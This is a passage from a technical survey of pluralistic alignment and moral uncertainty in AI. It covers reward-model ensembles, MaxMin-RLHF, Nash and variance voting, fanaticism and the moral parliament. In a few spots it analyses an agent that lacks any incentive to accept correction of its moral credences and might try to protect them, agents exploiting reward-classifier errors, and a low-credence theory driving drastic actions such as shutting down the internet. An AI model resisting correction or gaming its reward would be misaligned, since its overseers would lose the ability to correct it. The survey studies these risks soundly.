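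The most direct attempt to match a population uses an ensemble. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ such that, for every pair of answers, the weight behind each answer matches the share of people who prefer it:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] \;\approx\; P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

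If people split 60 to 40 between two options, a single reward function that always picks a side has a squared error of at least 0.16. Two functions with weights 0.6 and 0.4 can match the split exactly. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error allowed.

They trained eight reward models in sequence from Llama 3 8B, a small Meta language model, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. Three of their four datasets contained human judgements, averaging between 3.5 and 7.6 annotators per comparison. The fourth used scores from AI models. On every dataset, two to four reward models matched the splits in judgement on new prompts better than any single reward function that always picks a side could. The gains tapered off at about six models.

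An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60 per cent preference. The ensemble also provides several distinct rankings, and a developer could train a separate policy on each. Halpern and colleagues did not train these policies, but they confirmed that the ensemble's members ranked sampled answers differently. They suggest three ways to use the policies: show the user several answers or a consensus of them, let the user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight.

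A reward model that correctly predicts how people split on every pair of answers still does not reveal which groups exist. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, but B is the favourite of half the second population and of nobody in the first. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish such populations under mild conditions, according to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues.

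### Protecting the worst-off group

A calibrated ensemble records disagreement without settling it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) settles it by maximising the reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$. The rule gives a group the same protection whatever its size, but the developer must first identify the groups and put their rewards on a common scale.

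In the grant example, this rule does not reliably protect the low-income students. With the values in the table, mentioning the grant leaves high-income students at −1, while omitting it leaves everyone at 0, so the rule favors omitting it. If we instead measure each group's loss relative to its preferred answer, low-income students lose 20 when the grant is omitted and high-income students lose 1 when it is mentioned, so the rule favors mentioning it. The choice therefore depends on an arbitrary zero point, as it does for the worst-case planners in inverse reward design. The low quantile has the same problem, and it also favors omitting the grant with the table's values.

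Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's result with the best that a fixed mix of answers could give that group. Their method tries to do well on this measure for all groups at once, including overlapping ones. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings for evaluation. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix was on average 1.08 times as good as the method's result, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning. The method does this by using information about each user to give different people different answers, which does not help when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon.

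### Why a 60 to 40 split is not a credence of 0.6

Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people think an assistant should be frank when frankness hurts, the other 400 think it should comfort, and one side is right. If each person independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right, Bayes' rule moves even odds to about 3,000 to 1 in favour of frankness. If most of them copied their opinion from a few sources, the same votes might barely change the odds. If a shared bias makes people wrong more often than right, the vote is evidence for the minority view. The probability that frankness is right therefore depends on why people hold their views, and it would equal 0.6, the share who favour frankness, only by coincidence.

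Some votes may carry no information about values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having any preference, and that researchers still lack the tools to tell when this happens.

If 60% of people prefer frank answers, 0.6 is a reasonable credence that a randomly chosen user wants frankness. An assistant that has only this split can start at 0.6 and ask the user. The reply settles what that user wants, but not whether frankness is right. A system that represents only the split, and has measured it accurately, has nothing left to learn, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer.

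### If there is no true reward

The calculation with 1,000 people assumed that one side was right. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects that assumption for many conflicts between values. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often can't be measured on a common scale. On this view "there is no right weighting to know", so a posterior over weights would have nothing to converge on.

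A learner that models people's choices as one shared reward plus noise can still converge when the population is divided, becoming confident in whichever single reward fits the choices best. Gölz and colleagues describe that reward as belonging to a "mythical user" because it need not match anyone's values.

Spizzirri argues that keeping several objectives without ranking them only postpones the problem, because when the system acts, it must still weigh them implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time.

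One response is to treat the weights as shares of influence. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this with a jury of reward models, each fitted to one annotator's choices. The weights then need a political justification, such as giving each person equal influence, and do not have to be true. But evidence about what is right no longer changes them, so the system loses the moral uncertainty that was supposed to make it cautious. Proportional influence can also be dangerous. If 5 per cent of people favour a harmful answer, a system that samples policies by weight would give that answer about 5 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the population.

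Another answer is to add hypotheses about how values combine. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify averaging everyone's utility, which in the grant example favours mentioning the grant. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences, such as following one person chosen at random, which would leave the grant out 80 per cent of the time. A system with credences in both rules can be uncertain about which is correct, even if no single weighting of liberty and equality is correct.

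However, people's choices between answers are poor evidence about which rule is fair, so the credences would have to come from moral argument or from judgements about the rules themselves. The system would also need a way to act while unsure which rule is fair. Researchers studying credences in moral theories and bargaining between views are trying to provide one.

Spizzirri concludes that a specification of values should stay open to revision because any fixed one will eventually fit the world badly. This gives designers a reason to build systems that accept correction even if there is no true reward to discover.

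## Reinforcement learning with credences in rival moral theories

A designer who thinks that some moral theories may be mistaken needs credences in the theories themselves, rather than a survey of how many people favour each value. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple agents using ideas from moral philosophy about how to act under such uncertainty.

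In their set-up, each theory has a fixed credence and a function that scores every action in every state. The score, called the action's choiceworthiness, measures how strongly the theory favours the action and plays the role of the reward in ordinary training. The examples use utilitarian theories, which judge an action by its effect on everyone's well-being, and deontological theories, which judge it by rules and usually treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it.

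The two conflict in the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. In one version, the double trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for X people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley onto a side track where it will hit two people, or push a large man onto the track, which harms him but stops the trolley. With ten people on the main track, Ecoffet and Lehman's scores are:

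| | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The utilitarian scores count the people harmed, while the deontological scores count only harm that the agent causes. The deontological penalty is much larger for pushing the man than for diverting the trolley.

### Expected choiceworthiness and the problem of scale

The obvious way to combine the theories is to average their scores, weighted by credence. Philosophers call the result expected choiceworthiness:

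$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i\, W_i(a)$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of action $a$ under that theory. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), which combines models based on different ethical theories, discusses this rule as a leading proposal for moral uncertainty. The rule is easy to use in reinforcement learning because the weighted sum is an ordinary reward function.

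At equal credence, pushing has an expected choiceworthiness of −2.5, switching −1.5 and doing nothing −5, so the agent switches. If every deontological score is multiplied by 100, the deontological ranking stays the same, and pushing is still four times as bad as switching. But the averages become −200.5, −51 and −5, so the agent does nothing. Any multiplier above 8 has this effect, and any multiplier below one third makes the agent push the man, so the designer's choice of units can determine which of the three actions the agent takes.

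Ecoffet and Lehman found the same dependence in trained agents. They used the classic trolley problem, in which the agent can only switch the trolley towards one bystander or do nothing. Changing the deontological score for switching from −1 to −10 substantially altered when agents switched, although both numbers represent the same theory.

Two moral theories have no obvious common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of a choice that would halve average well-being and quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism favours the change because total well-being doubles, but average utilitarianism opposes it. Neither theory provides a way to tell whether the case for the change is stronger than the case against it.

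In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that comparing scores across moral theories makes sense. On their account, a theory with all its scores multiplied by 100 is a different theory, with its own claim about how much morality demands. They argue that an agent should divide its credence among these versions using the same kinds of intuition and argument that people use to choose between moral theories.

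This gives a designer a way to think about the scale, but the larger versions strongly affect the average even when they receive little credence. In the double trolley problem, suppose nine tenths of the credence in deontology goes to the original scores and one tenth to the version multiplied by 100. The average multiplier is then 10.9, which is above 8, so the agent does nothing.

### Nash voting

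Ecoffet and Lehman wanted methods that work without a common scale. They adopted a principle they call proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its scores. They developed two voting systems that follow this principle.

In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. Every voter starts an episode with the same budget. At each step it assigns a positive or negative vote to each action, and larger votes use up more of the budget. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total. Each voter learns to maximise its own theory's choiceworthiness over the whole episode. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing its strategy alone. Multiplying a theory's scores by 100 makes no difference, because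 the same votes remain optimal for it.

The credences scale the votes, while every theory gets the same budget. Ecoffet and Lehman explain this choice with a case in which the credences set the budgets instead, and a vote uses up the square of its size. Each theory can then cast a vote as large as the square root of its budget. With credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If a philosopher then distinguishes two variants of deontology that agree about this case, each gets a budget of 0.2, and together they can cast 0.89. Deontology now wins, although the total credence in it is still 0.4. Scaling the votes avoids this problem.

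Nash voting has two weaknesses of its own, both easy to see when there is only one decision to make. Suppose the credences are again 0.6 and 0.4, each voter has a budget of 1, and a vote uses up budget equal to its absolute size. The utilitarian voter puts its whole budget on pushing the man, which gives that option 0.6. The deontological voter can vote against pushing, vote for something else, or divide its budget between the two. Whatever it does, it can reduce pushing's lead over any other option by at most 0.4, so pushing wins.

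This way, the agent always chooses the option that ranks highest under the theory with the higher credence, regardless of how many people are on the track. It never chooses switching, which is tolerable under both theories but not the top option under either.

Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents behaved as this argument predicts. In the classic problem, the number of people in danger had no effect on the decision. In the double problem, the agents either pushed the man or did nothing, except in a few isolated cases where they chose the compromise.

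Two changes to the training reduced these faults. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row and the voters did not know how many people the second would involve, they saved some of their budget if the first was minor, so the number of people had some influence on the first decision. In another experiment, each voter trained against opponents whose goals it did not know, and the agent sometimes chose to switch. Much of the fault therefore came from voters that could predict their opponents and vote tactically.

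Training was also unstable. In some tasks the boundary between decisions kept moving, and it never settled in a double trolley problem repeated within an episode. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that a voter might steer the agent into situations that are critical for a rival theory, so that the rival uses up its budget before later decisions.

### Variance voting

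Variance voting removes the tactics by computing each theory's votes directly from its scores. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total choiceworthiness that theory $i$ can expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. To get the theory's vote $v_i$ for an action, the method subtracts the theory's average over the available actions, $m_i(s)$, and divides by a measure of how widely its scores usually vary:

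$$v_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - m_i(s)}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_a\, Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_a$ is the variance across the available actions. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total.

Multiplying a theory's scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of its fraction by 100, so its votes stay the same.

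Treat the double trolley problem as a single decision, again with ten people on the track. The utilitarian scores have a mean of −4.33 and a standard deviation of 4.03. For the deontological scores, the figures are −1.67 and 1.70. The votes are then:

| | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontology | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average at equal credence | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

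Switching wins comfortably, and it still wins for any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.23 and 0.88. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same pattern in their trained agents, which switched when the credences were fairly close and did so more readily as the number of people in danger rose.

They show that dividing by the standard deviation follows from Nash voting under certain conditions. Suppose a voter must report its theory's scores faithfully, except that it can shift them all by a constant or rescale them. Suppose also that each vote uses an amount of the voter's budget equal to the vote squared, and that the sequence of states is fixed. Shifting every vote by the same amount doesn't affect which action wins, so the voter picks the shift that uses the least budget, which is to subtract the mean. It then scales up its votes until they use the whole budget, which amounts to dividing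 by a multiple of $\sigma_i$.

#### Which decisions to average over

The expectation in the formula for $\sigma_i^2$ runs over all the states the agent encounters. Normalising the scores separately within each decision would discard information about stakes. When there are only two options, this turns every theory's scores into +1 and −1, so the theory with more credence wins even if, according to the other, a million lives are at risk. *Statistical normalization methods* gives another reason to avoid normalising within each decision, which is that any method of this kind can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A in three successive decisions.

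Averaging over many situations keeps some sensitivity to stakes. In the classic trolley problem, for example, each episode can count as one decision, with the number of people on the track varying evenly from 1 to 10. To switch the trolley, the agent then needs a credence in utilitarianism of more than 0.84 when two people are in danger, but only 0.37 when ten are.

These thresholds depend on which situations are included in the average. If the number of people ranged up to 1,000, the utilitarian scores would usually vary far more, so the same ten people would count for much less and the agent would need a credence of more than 0.98 to switch. The designer no longer has to choose a unit for each theory but must choose a representative set of moral problems, and that choice can matter just as much.

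#### Voting over a sequence of actions

Philosophers usually discuss moral uncertainty as a choice between complete options, but a reinforcement learning agent takes many small actions, and the value of each depends on what the agent does later. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's tasks, a guard protects the large man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie itself is morally neutral under utilitarianism and a minor wrong under deontology. If the agent lies and then doesn't push, it has done worse than nothing under deontology and no better than nothing under utilitarianism.

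Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, often lied but then did not push the man. Q-learning estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the best action will follow. The utilitarian estimate was therefore calculated as if the agent would go on to push the man, which produced a strong utilitarian vote for the lie. At the next step, the deontological vote outweighed the utilitarian one. Agents almost never lied without pushing when each theory's scores were instead estimated on the assumption that the compromise policy would also make the later decisions.

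### What each voting system gives up

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the only deterministic voting systems that meet two reasonable conditions are dictatorships, in which one predetermined voter decides everything. The first, the Pareto condition, rules out choosing B when every voter prefers A. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if A beats B, adding a third option does not make B win.

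Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition because, if every theory scores A above B, any sum of their scores with positive weights does too. Variance voting must therefore violate independence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting satisfies independence and violates the Pareto condition, since a Nash equilibrium can leave every voter worse off than some other outcome would.

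Arrow's theorem concerns voters who rank their options, but the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that the conflict remains with numerical scores if the method itself has to put them on a common scale. If choiceworthiness were already comparable between theories, expected choiceworthiness would satisfy both conditions without a dictator, because adding an option would not change the sums for the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow thought the analogous comparisons of utility between people were meaningless, while Amartya Sen argued that a planner may need them.

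To show what giving up independence means in practice, Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the classic trolley problem. With ten people on the track, the scores are:

| | Switch | Nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −10 | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The doomsday option ought to make no difference because both theories rank it last, but it raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores from 4.5 to 139, and that of the deontological scores only from 0.5 to 4.5. After normalisation, the nine extra people harmed by doing nothing therefore have very little weight. If we treat this as a single decision, the agent switches when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5 without the doomsday option, and above 0.77 with it.

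In the experiments, adding the doomsday option changed the decision from switching to doing nothing for many combinations of credence and stakes, even though no agent chose it. Agents that used Nash voting behaved the same way with and without the option.

Deleting options that every theory rejects would fix this example. But if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured the doomsday option, that option would have to stay in, and the distortion would return. An agent acting outside the laboratory will usually have some catastrophic actions available, so this failure could be common there.

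Choosing at random avoids Arrow's result, which covers only deterministic systems. For each decision, an agent could pick one theory, with a probability equal to its credence in that theory, and follow it. This rules out compromise between theories, and it is dangerous over many decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory, with a credence of 0.1 per cent, that opposes all technology and favours shutting down the internet forever. An agent that drew a theory 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of shutting it down.

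### When a theory with little credence decides everything

Even if all theories shared a scale, expected choiceworthiness would have another problem, fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a firefighting robot in a burning building. An unconscious person is visible in the room on the right. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot has time for only one room. The utilitarian theory favours the left room, where the expected number of people saved is two instead of one. The deontological theory imposes a near-absolute duty to rescue a person in immediate danger.

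| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99 per cent confident in a theory that favours going left. Philosophers call this fanaticism, meaning that a theory in which the agent has very little confidence determines what it does because the stakes are enormous under that theory.

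Szabo and colleagues formally define a rule as fanatical at level $k$ if, for any set of theories and options, someone can add theories with a total credence of at most $k$ that determine the ranking of the options by themselves. The definition requires this to be possible for every set because a low-credence theory can sometimes reasonably decide a case, for example by breaking a tie between two others.

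They prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. A rule that picks the option with the best worst-case score is also fanatical, because it ignores credences altogether. The same kind of pessimism keeps a robot out of lava in inverse reward design, but among moral theories it lets the theory that gives the lowest scores determine the choice.

They propose two alternatives. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a credence of $k$ at each end, and averages what is left. With $k = 0.1$, the robot ignores deontology and goes left. This rule is not fanatical at level $k$ or below, but it is at any higher level. The highest median chooses the option with the best credence-weighted median score and is not fanatical at any level.

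However, the median largely ignores stakes. As Szabo and colleagues acknowledge, a theory with more than half the credence determines the choice, however much is at stake according to the others. In the double trolley problem, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism would push the man, just as under Nash voting. Szabo and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of trimming may be the best compromise. Both rules also assume that the theories' scores are already comparable, so they do not solve the problem of scale.

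#### Infinite stakes

Some theories hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and the natural score for such an act is minus infinity. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by lying. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolute ban on lying. Any credence in the ban, however small, gives the lie an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity.

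Doug should also have some small credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die. More generally, almost any option has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule can't be used to choose.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord mainly reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem. Anyone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven faces it, and whatever solves that case will probably solve Doug's. They also suggest that absolutist theories might only rank options, with no meaningful measure of how much better one is than another. Such a theory could be counted in a vote without overriding the others.

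Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that decision theory's solutions to fanaticism will carry over to moral uncertainty. One solution is to limit how good or bad anything can be for an agent, but some serious moral theories have no such limit. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, each additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount. An agent with any credence in this theory has to include its scores in the calculation, and capping them would replace it with a different theory.

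Baker also rejects normalisation because it avoids fanaticism only by making the agent insensitive to stakes. In his example, an agent could lie to avoid a moment of social awkwardness.

| | Credence | Tell the truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 1/3 | 10 | −100 |
| Classical utilitarianism | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 4 | −32 |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness leads the agent to tell the truth, because one theory scores the lie as much worse than the truth, while the other scores it as only slightly better. If we normalise within this decision, each theory's scores become +1 and −1, and the agent lies.

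This is consistent with Ecoffet and Lehman's finding that variance voting responds to stakes, because their agents responded to differences between situations. Ten people in danger mattered more than two by the utilitarian theory's own standards. Variance voting still removes any overall difference in stakes between theories. If one theory holds that almost every moral decision is momentous and another that few are, normalisation gives them equal influence. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the first theory's large numbers mean anything, which is again the problem of scale.

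### Credences that change with the action

All these methods use the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that the credences should depend on the circumstances. In their version of the firefighting case, the robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room contains insulin that could keep many diabetics alive if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

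The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on a forecast about the blockade, which a small robot with little time and computing power may get wrong. A rule to rescue anyone in immediate danger requires no forecast. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the left room, but not for the right one.

They represent the circumstances with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of an action and a theory. In one version, the robot multiplies its initial credence by this number, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose it starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and gives the utilitarian forecast for the left room a reliability of 0.1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, so the credences for that room become 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room they remain 0.6 and 0.4.

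A robot in a novel situation might also put less credence in a rule-based theory, because rules tend to work badly in situations their authors did not foresee, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned.

#### Choosing what every theory rejects

Szabo and Modgil consider credences that vary from one action to another. They replace deontology with a two-level utilitarianism, which follows established rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it does not. It has a rule that covers the patient but none that covers the insulin. Because computing power is limited, only the judgement that comes from the rule is reliable.

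| | Credence for left room | Score for left room | Credence for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room by one point, but the robot goes right. This violates even the weak Pareto principle, under which the combined ranking should place one action strictly above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that this violation can occur under any method that combines the theories responsively, in a sense they define, if circumstances can change the credences for each action freely.

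They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They compare it to graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, most of the credence goes to the theory that gives low numbers for the left room and to the theory that gives high numbers for the right room. They conclude that the violation is not necessarily a defect, and that designers may need to reconsider the Pareto principle when credences depend on context.

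The comparison with Berkeley can also support the opposite conclusion. People usually consider the department figures a better guide than the overall figures to whether the university treated women unfairly. By analogy, the robot should trust what the theories all agree on over the combined score.

The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, they become 1 and 0. The theory still favours the left room by one point, but the left room's expected choiceworthiness is now 1 and the right room's is 0, so the robot goes left. With fixed credences, such a shift would not change which room has the higher average. When credences vary by action, the theories need a common zero as well as a common unit, and it is hard to see what would determine that zero.

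A designer could avoid these difficulties by treating the robot's uncertainty about how long the blockade will last as uncertainty about a fact. The robot could assign probabilities to the possible durations and use them to calculate each room's utilitarian score, without changing its credence in utilitarianism. This would not help if the robot lacked the computing power to estimate the probabilities, which is the situation that concerns Szabo and Modgil.

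### Ranking theories instead of weighing them

Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgement into computer programs, avoid credences. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, let the people responsible for a system rank the theories, with ties allowed. Moral information can take a different form for each theory. It might be a number for each outcome under a utilitarian theory, and only whether the agent broke a duty under a deontological one. Broken duties therefore don't have to be converted into units of well-being.

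Their planner chooses actions using a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection. For each possible outcome of an action, it checks whether someone looking back on the decision would have grounds for regret. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company will have reason to regret the missed chance if it makes the beauty product, but no reason to regret researching the drug even if the research fails, because the risk was reasonable. The planner picks the action with the lowest probability of justified regret.

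Kolker and colleagues applied the method to a case about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, which leaves a 16 per cent chance of survival. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 10 per cent chance that both die, and a 15 per cent chance each that only Hal or only Carla dies. With a score of −10 for each death, waiting is worth −8.4 and stealing −5. A utilitarian calculation therefore favours stealing, while a duty not to steal forbids it regardless of the probabilities.

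A ranking avoids the problem of scale, but it contains much less information than a set of credences. A designer who slightly favours one theory and a designer who is nearly certain of it could give the same ranking. In a strict ranking, a lower theory also matters only when the higher ones do not settle the choice, so a small gain for the first theory can outweigh any loss for the second.

### Where the scores and credences come from

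In all these examples, researchers wrote the scores by hand. Ecoffet and Lehman ran their experiments in small grid worlds where the agent knew exactly how many people were on the track. They trained each agent once, and where training was unstable they showed the result they judged most representative. A household robot would have to recognise for itself that someone was in pain or that an action broke a promise. Its classifiers would make mistakes, and a robot trained on their scores could learn to exploit those mistakes, as happens with reward models.

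Language models may be able to supply the scores for a wider range of situations. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based reasoning to new cases. It starts from 680 morally ambiguous scenarios labelled by people, and rewards both the decision and the reasoning behind it. The scenarios are far more realistic than a grid world, but the training teaches a model to follow a chosen framework and leaves open how to weigh several frameworks.

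The credences in these methods also come from outside the agent. Ecoffet and Lehman set them in advance and suggest that a designer could use personal judgement or a survey. They trained their networks with many different credences as an input, so the designer can change the credences later without retraining the agent. This makes correction easy but gives the agent no incentive to accept it. The agent acts as if its credences will never change, so it gains nothing by asking a person which theory is right. Once the variances have settled, variance voting maximises a fixed weighted sum of the theories' scores, just as an agent certain of that sum would. The agents in the experiments had no way to interfere with their credences, so the experiments could not show whether an agent would try to protect them.

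Ecoffet and Lehman call building an agent that revises its own credences an ambitious goal for future work. Such an agent would need an account of what counts as evidence for a moral theory, and ordinary experience does not obviously provide such evidence. In a trolley problem, for example, the agent can count the people the trolley hit, but the count doesn't favor utilitarianism or deontology because both predict the same number.

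## The moral parliament and bargaining between theories

When there is only one decision to make, an agent using Nash voting follows the theory with the most credence, because that theory's voter has no reason to compromise. In 2009 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a procedure meant to produce compromises. The agent imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

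*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post inviting readers to make the idea precise, reproduces Bostrom's example of someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. This person's parliament would mostly pursue selfish ends. But the utilitarian delegates could trade their influence on most issues for concessions on the few they consider most important, so the person might donate some income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

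### Why the delegates believe in a lottery

If the option with the most votes wins, 51 delegates out of 100 can pass whatever they like without bargaining with the other 49. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. The option with the most votes still wins, so the agent never has to act on a random draw.

The double trolley problem shows how this encourages compromise. The scores, with utilitarianism first, were −1 and −4 for pushing the man, −2 and −1 for switching the trolley, and −10 and 0 for doing nothing. Suppose there are 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 deontological ones. In an ordinary vote the utilitarians would win and the agent would push. If the delegates believe in the lottery and each side votes for its favourite, they expect a 60 per cent chance that the agent pushes and a 40 per cent chance that it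 does nothing. The average score is then −4.6 for the utilitarians and −2.4 for the deontologists. Switching is better for both sides, so they have a reason to agree on it.

The delegates also have a reason to break the agreement. The table gives the average score under utilitarianism and then under deontology, assuming that a delegate who breaks the agreement votes for their own favourite option.

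| | Deontologists keep the deal | Deontologists break it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians keep the deal | −2, −1 | −5.2, −0.6 |
| Utilitarians break it | −1.4, −2.8 | −4.6, −2.4 |

Each side does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the compromise holds only if promises are binding. The forum post lists such dilemmas among the open questions. Bostrom also wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates, but he had no full set of negotiation rules and had not specified who sets the agenda.

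### The fuller version

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls the imagined lottery "proportional chances voting". Before the vote, delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. The paper illustrates this with Kira, who is choosing dinner and has credence in four moral views.

| | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrate welfare counts (30%) | All animals' welfare counts (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
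|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

If Kira follows the view with the most credence, she orders the pork pie, although she is 60 per cent confident that this is wrong. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect a parliament to choose the curry. Most delegates strongly oppose the pie, and those who count all animals strongly oppose the clams. The curry is wrong on the human-welfare view only because Kira would enjoy it a little less, so no delegate strongly opposes it. The prediction is an informed guess, because the example does not specify how strongly each view favours each dish.

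The parliament limits fanaticism because credence alone determines a theory's number of delegates. A theory that treats every decision as high-stakes gets no extra seats. Stakes can still matter, since delegates can concede a vote they care little about to win one they care about more.

This trading requires several decisions or a compromise option. One contributor to the forum discussion described a single choice between A and B in which the parliament chooses A because a theory with slightly more than half the credence marginally favours it, even though the other theory considers A vastly worse. Other contributors suggested adding dummy motions so the delegates have something to trade, or having them negotiate before they know which decisions will arise.

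Newberry and Ord acknowledge a related problem. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and one ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. In pairwise votes, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so each option loses to another. If the parliament handles decisions separately, it can also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Considering a lifetime's decisions together would solve this, but nobody could do the calculation.

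They also admit that the model is incomplete. Political theorists disagree about the best design for a parliament, and other rules for moral uncertainty can be described as parliaments too. Expected choiceworthiness, for example, corresponds to a parliament in which delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins. The proposal is therefore a family of methods from which a designer still has to choose.

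### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the negotiation precise by dropping the vote. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula in economics. It requires a disagreement point, which gives each theory's score $d_i$ if the negotiation fails. Among the options that leave no theory below this point, the agent picks the one that maximises

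$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

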